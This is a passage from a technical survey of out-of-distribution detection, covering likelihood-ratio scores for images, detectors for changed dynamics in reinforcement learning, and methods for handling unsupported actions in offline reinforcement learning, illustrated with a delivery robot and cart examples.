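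The study therefore built a harder pair, CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with it. The linear test had an AUROC of 0.60, the version based on an autoregressive network 0.58, and the compression score with that network 0.61. Applying the linear test to the reconstruction errors of a VAE raised the AUROC to 0.84. On artificial images with smaller differences in content, no test was consistently best, and plain likelihood was often as good as any. The researchers concluded that without examples of the OOD data, a test may have to be designed for each problem. The compression score also did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 images when it used an autoregressive network trained on TinyImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.39.

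### Whether the ratio is a patch

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) disputes the many papers that present likelihood ratios as corrections to a score that failed. It accepts low density as a reasonable sign that an input is an outlier, meaning rare under the training distribution p, but treats OOD detection as the task of deciding whether the input came from some other distribution, p_out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by p_out(x)/p(x) gives the highest possible detection rate for that task at every false-alarm rate.

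Since p_out is unknown, every ratio method uses a substitute, called an OOD proxy. Ren and colleagues use a model of corrupted data, and Serrà and colleagues use a compressor. Others use a model of general images, or one limited to small patches of the training images. Plain likelihood is also a ratio, with a constant as the proxy. On this view, the constant is a poor choice of p_out, and the ratio itself needs no correction.

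The analysis by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly supports them. If the OOD data comes from Q and the proxy is R, the average ratio score is

E_Q[s(x)] = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R).

The entropy of Q, which distorts plain likelihood, cancels out. But the score still depends on how well the proxy fits the OOD data, and the lemma's guarantee holds only when the proxy equals the true p_out. The table shows the consequence in the Gaussian example, with average scores per value, in nats, for ID data with variance 1 and two kinds of OOD data.

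| Proxy | ID, variance 1 | OOD, variance 0.25 | OOD, variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (plain likelihood) | 1.42 | 1.04 | 2.92 |
| Gaussian, variance 4 | −0.32 | −0.60 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian, variance 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.22 | −1.65 |

With a wide proxy, the score detects the high-variance data but rates the low-variance data as more familiar than ID data. A narrow proxy has the opposite effect. An equal mixture of the two Gaussians detects both, because in 3,072 dimensions the log density of the mixture is almost exactly that of whichever component is larger at a given point. All the scores use the true ID density, so they differ only in the proxy.

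The framework is also so broad that being able to write a score as a ratio is no evidence that the score is good. Zhang and Wischik show that a classifier's uncertainty H(x) can be written as a ratio with a proxy proportional to exp(H(x)) · p(x). The same construction works for nearly any score, good or bad. They are right that the ratio is principled, but the principle doesn't determine which proxy to use, and they leave open how to find one that works for many kinds of OOD data.

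*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) applies the framework to text rather than images, and describes the proxy as how a person's idea of the OOD data enters the score. Newer generators still require choosing a proxy, as the Diffusion Transformer's failure on textures showed in 2025.

The mixture result suggests that the delivery robot's engineers could compute two ratios, one with a model of general outdoor photographs and one with a compressor, and use the larger as the novelty score. The first ratio might detect the snowy courtyard, and the second should detect a frozen grey frame. The image results above come from pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels, so the engineers would have to check both proxies on recordings from the robot's own camera.

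## Detecting novel states and changed dynamics in reinforcement learning

The scores described so far don't account for the agent's previous action, so they can miss a dynamics shift such as the ice on the car's brakes. Suppose a policy pushes a cart along a track towards a target. In training, each push moved the cart 1.0 units on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then a wheel bearing starts to seize, and the same push moves the cart only 0.6 units. The cart is in a position it occupied thousands of times in training, so a novelty score for single states stays low. But the cart moved 0.4 units less than the training average, an error of four standard deviations.

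### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar transitions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish two ways an agent can leave its training conditions. It can reach a state it met too rarely in training, as when a cart rolls onto a newly built extension of its track where pushes work as before. The dynamics can also shift, as when the cart's bearing seizes. The paper points out that a detector built to find changed transitions cannot identify unfamiliar states.

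The agent's own actions make changed transitions harder to detect. If a cart's bearing starts to seize, a policy that reads the cart's position after every push can compensate by pushing more times. Reaching a target 10 units away then takes about 17 pushes instead of 10, but every position on the way is familiar, so an out-of-distribution score computed on single states may never rise.

### Scoring a transition with a forward model

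A forward model is a network that predicts the next state s_{t+1} from the current state s_t and the action a_t. Engineers train it on logs of normal runs, usually to predict the change in state, because consecutive states are so alike that a network could predict the next one fairly well by copying the current one. Let e_t be the observed change minus the predicted change. If the errors on normal data are roughly Gaussian with covariance Σ, a natural novelty score for the transition is

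s(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = −log q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = ½ e_tᵀ Σ⁻¹ e_t + constant.

Apart from the constant and the factor ½, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed on prediction errors instead of features. For the cart, e_t is −0.4 and Σ is 0.01, so the first term is 8, compared with an average of 0.5 on normal pushes.

A large prediction error can also come from the model. The network may be too small, or it may predict a single Gaussian when the same push has two possible outcomes, as on a worn joint in the track where the wheel sometimes catches. The Gaussian is then centred between the two outcomes and matches neither.

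The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, makes some allowance for this. It trains several networks, each on a different random resample of the logs, and each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. At every step, each of the M networks draws K random predictions ŝ. In the version that Mittag and colleagues implement in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest prediction:

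s(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = min_{m,k} ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^(m,k)‖².

Suppose the ensemble draws four predictions for the cart's movement, 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.10. A real movement of 1.0 is 0.05 from the nearest prediction and scores 0.05² = 0.0025. A movement of 0.6 scores 0.25² = 0.0625, 25 times as much. If the networks have learned both outcomes for the worn joint, some predictions may fall near each, and either outcome then scores low. But with enough draws, a stray prediction will also land near a faulty movement, which then scores low too. The formula also adds errors in metres to errors in radians, so an engineer should rescale the state variables first.

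A related score, ensemble disagreement, measures how much the networks' predictions differ from one another, without comparing them to what happened next. All the networks predict that the push will move the cart about 1.0, so the score stays low even as the cart falls behind the prediction. Disagreement is better suited to finding states and actions that the logs barely cover.

### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

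If the bearing is only slightly stiff and a push moves the cart 0.9, the error is one standard deviation, which happens in normal operation all the time. The evidence lies in the repetition. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds it up:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k).

Here e_t is the monitored quantity, ν is its normal average, and k is a slack term subtracted from the sum at every step. The detector raises an alarm when g_t exceeds the threshold τ.

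For the cart, e_t is the shortfall of each push in standard deviations, so ν is 0, and the engineer sets k to 0.5 and τ to 5. In normal operation the slack lowers the sum by half a unit per push on average, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero. With the stiff bearing, the shortfall averages 1, so the sum climbs by about half a unit per push. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the alarm comes after about 10 pushes on average, and a healthy cart triggers a false alarm about once in 930 pushes. A threshold on single pushes with the same false alarm rate would take about 52 pushes on average to catch the fault. To also catch pushes that are too strong, the engineer runs a second sum with the sign reversed.

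The calculation assumes that errors on successive steps are independent. But a forward model that is slightly wrong in the same direction throughout a long bend will raise the sum even when the robot has no fault. The slack has to be larger than these persistent errors, so small faults go undetected.

### Time-series features

One-step prediction error is poor at detecting faults that change slowly. Suppose a position sensor acquires an offset n_t with variance v. The observed movement is then wrong by n_{t+1} − n_t, whose variance is 2v(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between consecutive offsets. If the offsets are independent, this variance is 2v. If ρ is 0.95, it is 0.1v, so the typical one-step error is about 4.5 times smaller even though the offset itself has the same variance.

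In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) built test scenarios with time-correlated noise and a detector for them, DEXTER. It treats each state variable as a separate time series, cuts it into short windows, and computes 794 descriptive statistics for each window, such as autocorrelations, skewness and properties of the Fourier spectrum. An isolation forest, which is a collection of decision trees that split the data at random points, then scores these statistics. A window counts as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. Each state variable has its own forest, and the final score is the average across forests. DEXTER uses no forward model and ignores the agent's actions.

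Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the forests and replace the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading x_w is to the earlier readings in the window:

κ = c · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x_w − x_i)², summed over i = 1, …, w − 1,

and c and σ are scaling constants. Take a window of four readings that normally looks like (5, 5, 5, 5), with mean 5 and d = 0. A constant sensor offset gives (7, 7, 7, 7), which moves the mean to 7 and leaves d at 0. Jitter such as (5, 7, 3, 5) leaves the mean at 5 and raises d to 8.

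Aljaafari and colleagues added correlated noise to the observations in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm, with six noise settings for each. The detector DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 11 of the 12 settings. On the pole task, PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 and DEEDEE's from 0.84 to 0.96. DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER in six settings, lower in five and the same in one, but it trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes.

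The order reversed when the fault changed how the reaching arm responded to commands. Under severe scaling, noise or offset in the commands, or an outside force, PEDM reached 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE only 0.65 to 0.72. This pattern did not hold for scaled commands in a second task, in which the arm pushes an object. There, PEDM was at chance but DEEDEE was not.

These AUROCs compare the steps before a fault with the steps after it in the same rollout, which can make a useless detector look good.

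### Matched-time evaluation

Novelty scores change over a normal run. A spacecraft's motion is harder to predict at touchdown than during descent, so a forward model's errors rise late in a healthy landing. Experimenters usually inject a fault partway through a run, so all the faulty steps come late. A detector whose score rises with time will therefore separate the steps before the fault from those after it, even if the fault has no effect on the score.

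Suppose a detector's score climbs from 2 to 5 during a fault-free rollout and does the same in a rollout with a fault. Comparing late steps with early steps in the faulty rollout gives an AUROC close to 1, although the fault did not affect the score. Matched-time evaluation compares the faulty rollout's scores after the onset with scores over the same steps of a fault-free rollout that uses the same random seed. Both sets of scores contain the same drift, so the AUROC is 0.5.

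In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land using four engine commands. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal rollouts of one trained policy. They injected nine kinds of fault, each into 20 rollouts of up to 500 steps, starting a third of the way through. Five kinds edit the recording of a clean run, for example by adding noise, zeroing some readings or replacing each observation with an older one. The other four act during the run. In one, an engine command sticks. In the other three, the spacecraft's movements become too large, either suddenly, gradually or only when the main engine fires.

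The largest correction was to a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge, whose average AUROC fell from 0.90 in the before-and-after comparison to 0.54 in the matched one. Mittag and colleagues also labelled the later part of clean rollouts as anomalous. Since these rollouts contained no anomaly, the AUROC should have been 0.5, but the same detector scored 0.81, and five others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

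PEDM kept the highest average after matching, at 0.874, down from 0.935. A detector based on simple window statistics was next at 0.839. PEDM led on the three faults that enlarge movements, but its AUROC fell from 0.93 when movements were 120% too large to 0.61 when they were 15% too large. The stuck engine soon carried the spacecraft into unusual states, and kernel density estimation, which models the training states by placing a small bump of probability on each, did best on that fault even though it uses neither actions nor transitions. No detector did well on delayed observations, where the best AUROC was 0.70, because an observation from a few steps ago is still ordinary.

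Matching each faulty run with a normal run from the same starting state removes drift from the comparison, but the detector's scores still drift. A deployed detector with one fixed threshold will therefore raise more false alarms late in a run unless the engineer corrects for the phase of the run. Matching also requires a simulator that can replay the same starting state without the fault. On a physical robot, the nearest substitute is a set of normal runs of the same task, aligned by time.

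### ACTI and the forward-only version

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the benchmark to six simulated environments and fifteen detectors, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. Their new detector, ACTI, adds a reverse model q_r, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. The raw score compares the two directions:

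i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t),

where q_f is the forward model. A landing leg that hits the ground is hard to predict in either direction, and the hope was that subtracting would cancel the shared difficulty and leave whatever was truly abnormal.

The detector then processes i_t in two further steps:

1. Subtract the average μ(t) of i_t at time step t in normal runs, take the absolute value, and divide by the standard deviation σ(t) at that step: z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t).
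2. Average z_t over the last 20 steps to get the novelty score.

With the absolute value, a raw score far below normal also counts as suspicious, much as a typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high or low. The absolute value was essential on the video game Breakout, where the AUROC was 0.92 with it and about 0.5 with the signed difference, whether high or low values counted as anomalous.

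The table shows matched-time AUROCs for six of the fifteen detectors. The first numeric column averages over the four kinds of fault that Mittag and colleagues could inject reliably in all six environments. The other two columns cover enlarged movements in LunarLander and in Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing itself upwards.

| Detector | What it scores | Four shared faults | Enlarged movements, LunarLander | Enlarged movements, Acrobot |
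|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Transitions | 0.958 | 0.805 | 0.96 |
| PEDM | Transitions | 0.917 | 0.790 | 0.948 |
| DEXTER | Windows of states | 0.905 | 0.737 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predictions | 0.864 | 0.536 | 0.587 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Single states | 0.827 | 0.545 | 0.537 |
| Kernel density | Single states | 0.715 | 0.602 | 0.554 |

In the last two columns, as with the seizing bearing, scores for single states and disagreement between predictions detect changed dynamics not much better than chance, while transition scores still work. Breakout is an exception, where the Mahalanobis distance detected enlarged movements better than PEDM did, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.727. The experimenters could alter only the observations fed back to the policy in that game, which probably made the altered observations unusual in themselves.

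Mittag and colleagues also tested whether the reverse model was responsible for ACTI's lead, using a forward-only version that replaces i_t with −log q_f and keeps the same two processing steps. For the cart's push of 0.6, the first step gives about (8 − 0.5)/0.71 ≈ 10.6, where 0.71 is the standard deviation of the score on normal pushes. The forward-only version's AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. It raised the alarm about two steps sooner and did significantly better on a measure of precision. It also needs one network instead of two, so they recommend it over ACTI. They suggest that subtracting μ(t) already removes the difficulty that the reverse model was meant to cancel.

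Most of the measurable gain came from averaging. At the middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm by four steps. Adjusting for the time step added 0.009. Giving the models the agent's action added only 0.010 over all severities, because the test policies were nearly deterministic and the state alone almost determined the action. The benefit would probably be larger for a policy that varies its actions more. In a pilot with one policy and no matched-time control, the action had seemed to add 0.09.

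PEDM scores each step on its own, so much of ACTI's 0.041 lead over it may come from averaging over steps rather than from a better model. An engineer who already runs PEDM could try smoothing its score before replacing it. ACTI is also faster, taking under two microseconds per transition compared with about 220 for PEDM, but both are fast enough for a robot that has 20 milliseconds per step. DEXTER took about 18 milliseconds on the median environment, which would leave almost no time for the policy.

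Mittag and colleagues repeated the test on clean rollouts, and eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, again separated the later steps from the earlier ones. The adjustment for the time step is meant to reduce this drift, but it assumes that the agent is in a similar situation at step 300 of every run. That is reasonable for a spacecraft that always starts at the same height. The delivery robot might be in a lift at step 300 on one route and in a corridor on another, so its engineers would have to adjust for something like location or speed instead.

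### Where the threshold sits

The AUROCs above don't measure how soon an alarm comes, and PEDM's delay differs greatly between the two benchmarks. In the six-environment study, PEDM raised its first alarm an average of 12.5 steps after the fault began, and ACTI after 11.1. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5% of normal steps also raised an alarm. On a robot that checks fifty times a second, that is about 150 false alarms a minute, though many would come in clusters that an operator would experience as one.

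*OOD-RL-Bench* set PEDM's threshold to the highest score on any held-out normal transition. PEDM then took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to detect a fault, so in many rollouts it hardly fired at all. The environments and faults differ between the two studies, but the threshold is probably the main reason for the gap. A detector using the window statistics caught suddenly enlarged movements after 27 steps, against 297 for PEDM, and its AUROC was only slightly lower (0.90 against 0.93).

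CUSUM did poorly in both benchmarks. It was at chance on LunarLander, and in the six-environment study it averaged an AUROC of 0.740 and took 183 steps to raise an alarm. In that study it summed deviations of the state from its mean, which a moving agent produces in normal operation. The cart calculation summed a forward model's errors instead, so the poor results are weak evidence about that use.

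### Injected faults and real ones

All of these faults are artificial. Experimenters chose them from a short list and introduced them abruptly at a fixed step in a simulator. In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment because they could not control the fault's severity or because the simulation became unstable. They did this without looking at any detector's results, which guards against choosing faults that favour one method, but the exclusions leave delayed observations untested in four of the six environments.

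Only one of the four faults behind the 0.958 figure, the stuck actuator, acts during the run. The other three edit the recording afterwards, so the policy never reacted to the corrupted readings. A real sensor fault affects the policy's next action and then the next state, which might make it easier or harder to detect. The table's columns for enlarged movements are better evidence about changed dynamics, although they cover only two environments.

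The benchmarks provide even less evidence about familiar dynamics in unfamiliar places. Mittag and colleagues added a score for unusual combinations of state and action to ACTI, which brought no gain and delayed the alarm by about five steps. But none of their nine faults was designed to put the agent somewhere new while leaving its movements predictable. If the delivery robot rolls out of the building onto a smooth road, its wheels respond to commands just as they did in the corridor, so a forward model of wheel movements will not detect the change. The engineers would also need a score for the camera image, with its own threshold.

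The labels also count every step after the onset as anomalous, but a fault that enlarges movements only while the main engine fires may leave the other steps entirely normal. A perfect one-step detector would score every affected step above every clean one but couldn't distinguish the unaffected steps from clean ones. If the engine fires on a share p of the steps, the detector's AUROC is p + (1 − p)/2, which is only 0.65 for p = 0.3. The best AUROC for this fault on LunarLander was 0.64, so the labels may account for part of the apparent difficulty. A score that averages over many steps can partly avoid this limit because it carries evidence from affected steps into later ones.

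None of these labels shows whether the policy did worse. In the tests with correlated noise, the lightest setting was the amount of noise that cuts the agent's total reward by 1%. DEEDEE detected it on the pole task with an AUROC of up to 0.90, which counts as a success in the benchmark. An operator whose robot stopped each time it lost 1% of its performance would probably switch the detector off. The strongest setting, which halves the reward, gave about the same AUROC on that task, so the operator could not tell from the score alone which of the two faults the robot had.

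## Detecting unsupported actions in offline reinforcement learning

A forward model detects changed dynamics only after the agent acts. If a policy was trained on a fixed log, an engineer can also check an action before the agent takes it by testing whether the log contains any evidence of that action's effects.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from a log of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each made up of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy, β, is whoever or whatever chose those actions, such as a team of human drivers. Because the learner never acts during training, the method suits settings where trial and error is dangerous. The learner aims to do better than β by combining the best parts of different runs, so it has to estimate the value of actions that β rarely or never took.

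An action is unsupported in a state if β never or almost never takes it there. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 100 visits to a spot facing a glass door, where the drivers turned left 60 times, turned right 39 times, stopped once and never drove forward. The spot is familiar and "forward" is the most common action in the log, so a score for the state alone or the action alone would stay low even though the combination is new.

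### Why unlogged actions look best

Most offline methods learn Q-values, or estimates of future reward, with a discount factor γ that makes each reward count a little less for every step of delay. Training moves the Q-value of each logged action towards a target, the Bellman backup:

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

The maximum in the target covers all actions, including ones that aren't in the log. Suppose that at the glass door the network estimates 5 for left, 6 for right, 2 for stop and 9 for forward, because driving forward worked in nearly every other corridor. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the logged move that brought the robot to the door gets a target of 8.9 instead of the 5.9 it would get if forward were excluded. Training on that target makes the value of the logged move wrong too. An agent that could act would hit the door once and lower its estimate, but the log has no record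 of driving forward there, so training on it can't correct the 9.

This bias arises even if the network isn't optimistic on average. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with variance 1. The average estimate is 0, but the expected maximum is about 1.54. If every backup draws new errors of this size, the bias b in the targets follows b ← γ(b + 1.54). With γ = 0.99, the bias is about 1.5 after one backup, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred, and it approaches 152. More data reduces the errors only for actions in the log.

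Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error and measured its effect on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents at the same time with the same algorithm on the same transitions, but only one chose the actions. The agent that learned from the other's experience did far worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million transitions from an expert soon abandoned the expert's actions, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found that adding more expert runs to the log didn't help, perhaps because they contained the same few actions.

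### Modelling the logged behaviour

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), limits the choice to actions that resemble logged ones. A variational autoencoder G learns to generate the actions that β would take in a given state. The policy draws n candidates from it, lets a second network ξ adjust each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest Q-value:

π(s) = argmax over a_i + ξ(s, a_i, Φ) of Q(s, a_i + ξ(s, a_i, Φ)), with a_i drawn from G(s) for i = 1, …, n.

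With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the BCQ policy imitates the logged actions. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ was the only method in the comparison that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, though plain imitation did better on the expert data.

At the glass door, a good generative model would almost never propose "forward", so the maximum would almost always exclude the 9. But BCQ can also miss rare actions that are worth keeping. If it samples ten candidates, an action that β takes 1% of the time appears among them only about 10% of the time.

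Kumar, Tucker and colleagues object that staying close to the logged frequencies is needlessly strict. If β chose at random, a policy that copied its frequencies would be random too, even where the log shows which action is best. Their method, BEAR, aims to constrain only the support, the set of actions that β takes with at least some probability ε:

Π_ε = {π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε}.

With ε = 0.05, the constraint allows a policy at the door to turn right every time, although the drivers did so on only 39% of visits. It forbids driving forward. It also forbids stopping, because the drivers stopped only once. Emergency stops are rare in any careful driver's log, so a builder should exempt them from this kind of constraint.

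Since β is unknown, BEAR compares n actions x_i from the log with m actions y_j from the policy, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_i′) − (2/nm) Σ k(x_i, y_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(y_j, y_j′),

where k measures how similar two actions are. This quantity compares whole distributions and is zero only if they match, so it can only approximate a constraint on support.

Staying close to the logged data can also remove the benefit of learning. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested methods that do this on data from a single behaviour policy, and they failed to outperform that policy.

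### Penalising unlogged actions or never querying them

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no model of β. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = α E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_(a∼β) Q(s, a) ] + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

The log-sum is close to the highest Q-value in the state, and it is the energy score from image classification with its sign flipped. The penalty pushes each action's Q-value down in proportion to the action's softmax share minus its share of the logged actions. At the door, "forward" has a softmax share of 0.94 and a logged share of 0, so its Q-value falls. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the other values change little because the squared-error term keeps logged actions near their targets. Unlogged actions have no target to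 counteract the penalty.

Once the value of "forward" has fallen well below the others, the penalty begins to change the values of the logged actions. Turning right then has a softmax share of about 0.72 but makes up only 0.39 of the logged actions, so the penalty lowers its value. It raises the value of turning left, which is more common in the log but worse. If α is too large, the penalty can therefore reverse a correct ranking.

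When α is large enough, CQL's estimate of the policy's average value in each state is, with high probability, below the true value, but this guarantee does not cover individual Q-values. In tests on logs that mixed random and expert runs of three simulated robots, CQL scored between 91 and 111, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. The other methods mostly scored below 31. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, for two of these robots, CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. CQL's pull towards common actions is a plausible reason.

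Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the question. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never compute a Q-value for an unlogged action during training. They fit a state value V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions with an asymmetric loss,

L_V = E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The setting τ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to a detector's threshold. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average of the logged values. Higher settings give more weight to the better actions, and V approaches the best logged value as τ approaches 1. At the door, V is 5.36 for τ = 0.5, 5.84 for τ = 0.9 and 5.98 for τ = 0.99, all calculated without using the 9.

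The method then trains the Q-values towards r + γV(s′). Kostrikov and colleagues use two stages because an expectile taken directly over the targets would also reward a poor action that once led somewhere good by luck. Finally, the policy imitates the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β′(Q − V)), where β′ is a constant. With β′ = 3, the policy at the door turns right about 93% of the time.

On six datasets from three mazes, where a policy usually has to join parts of different runs, IQL's scores totalled 378, against 304 for CQL and 100 for plain imitation. On nine walking and running datasets, CQL scored slightly higher, with 698 to IQL's 692. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected earlier comparisons that had set new methods' scores on one version of the datasets against CQL's lower scores on another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, concludes that a policy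 can improve on the behaviour in its log without maximising over unsupported actions.

### Ending the episode where the model is unreliable

MOReL is the method closest to a novelty detector. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, learn a forward model from the log and train the policy inside it, as if it were a simulator. An unknown state-action detector marks the places where the model may be wrong. In theory, a pair (s, a) counts as known only if the model's predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to lie within a distance α of the true one. In practice, the method trains four models from different random starts and scores each pair by their largest disagreement:

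s(s, a) = max_(i,j) ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖.

If the score exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a state called HALT, where the agent receives a reward of −κ at every later step. With κ equal to the largest possible reward R and γ = 0.99, HALT has a value of −100R, the lowest possible.

Disagreement between forward models did poorly at detecting changed dynamics, but it is better suited to finding what the log doesn't cover. Suppose the four models predict that "forward" at the glass door moves the robot 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 metres. The score is the largest gap between predictions, 0.9, which is far higher than for a left turn on which the models agree. But if all four have learned from the open corridors that "forward" always means a metre, they will all predict 1.0 and the score will be zero, even if that prediction is wrong.

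Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic simulator can't exceed its real value by more than certain error terms. One of these, 2γRα/(1 − γ)², comes to 198R when γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01. All possible values lie between −100R and 100R, so the guarantee is informative only when model errors are much smaller. The experiments are better evidence, since the simulated value never substantially exceeded the real one. Across 12 standard datasets, MOReL's average score was 64, against 55 for CQL. Without the detector, training in the model at first did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, but performance could collapse after a few hundred updates.

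The detector could not compensate for poor training data. MOReL's four-legged robot achieved a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random policy.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's hard cut between known and unknown state-action pairs with MOPO's graded approach, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the hard cut but ends the episode with a reward of zero. That works as a penalty only if continuing is worth more than zero. A robot that loses a point for every second until it delivers its parcel could score higher by seeking out unfamiliar situations, because ending the episode stops the losses.

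The five methods treat "forward" at the door differently, and only some of them leave a component that could raise an alarm after training.

| Method | Treatment of "forward" at the glass door | Use for a run-time alarm |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | The generative model rarely proposes it | The model can score a proposed action |
| BEAR | The constraint discourages the policy from choosing it | Little, since it compares sets of actions |
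| CQL | Training lowers its Q-value | None, since a low value may mean bad or unlogged |
| IQL | Training never looks up its Q-value | None |
| MOReL | The simulated episode ends if the models disagree | Disagreement can score a proposed action |

### Random network distillation

An ensemble of forward models is costly to train, and random network distillation (RND) offers a cheaper score. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced it to reward agents for visiting new states. A network g with random weights stays fixed, and a second network f learns to reproduce g's outputs on the training data. The novelty score is the remaining error,

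s(s, a) = ‖f(s, a) − g(s, a)‖²,

which should be high where f had no examples. In a test on handwritten digits, the error on one class fell as the share of that class in the training data rose. A perfect training procedure would defeat the method, because f could then match g everywhere.

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, turned the idea around and subtracted a novelty score from the reward. Its position in the formula matters. Subtracting s(s, a) from the reward of a logged transition does almost nothing, because logged pairs score low. They therefore subtract it inside the maximum:

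y = r + γ max_a′ [Q(s′, a′) − s(s′, a′)].

If "forward" at the door scores 5 and the logged turns score 0, the estimate for "forward" drops from 9 to 4, and turning right has the highest estimate, 6.

Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded that RND is "not discriminative enough" to separate logged state-action pairs from others, so they used the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder instead. They suspected that RND works on images because even random convolutional networks extract useful features from them, while random networks may not do the same for joint angles and motor commands.

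*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) instead attributes RND's failure to how the networks combine state and action. With a simple combination, the policy could not learn to choose actions with low scores, even if the scores correctly identified unfamiliar actions. The paper proposes feature-wise linear modulation, in which one input sets a scale and a shift for the hidden features computed from the other. With this change, RND worked as a penalty.

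Which explanation is correct matters for building an alarm, because an alarm only has to separate logged from unlogged actions, while a training penalty must also slope in a direction the policy can follow. An engineer can measure this separation directly by computing RND's AUROC between held-out logged actions and random actions in the same states. If it is high, the 2021 result is no reason to reject RND for monitoring.

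Random network distillation (RND) has other weaknesses. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, found its scores inconsistent and replaced the single random network with a distribution of random networks, which adds an approximate count of how often the data covers an input. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that a raw RND score is a distance without a scale, and that no rule determines how fast it falls as data accumulates. A score of 5 therefore can't be interpreted until a calibration set shows which scores are normal for that pair of networks.

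### Unlogged actions that are good

Suppose a log contains steering angles of 0 and 1 degree on a straight corridor. An angle of half a degree is safe but not in the log. Penalizing every action outside the log makes the policy worse here, and an alarm would be a nuisance.

*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows the maximum to include actions close to logged ones, then blends the result with the maximum over logged actions alone so that errors spread less. In the ten-action example, giving the wider maximum a weight of one quarter would cut the limiting bias from 152 to 38 if the logged values had no errors. However, an action close to logged ones can still be unsafe. For example, two nearby steering angles may pass on either side of a narrow post that the angle between them would hit.

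More recent methods try to sort unlogged actions into good and bad. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that indiscriminate caution prevents a policy from generalising, and proposes a way to select the beneficial actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) detects unsupported actions before judging them. It trains one diffusion model on the logged actions and another on the logged states. It adds noise to a proposed action, removes the noise in a single step, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the action is unsupported. It then predicts where the action would lead and suppresses or encourages it accordingly.

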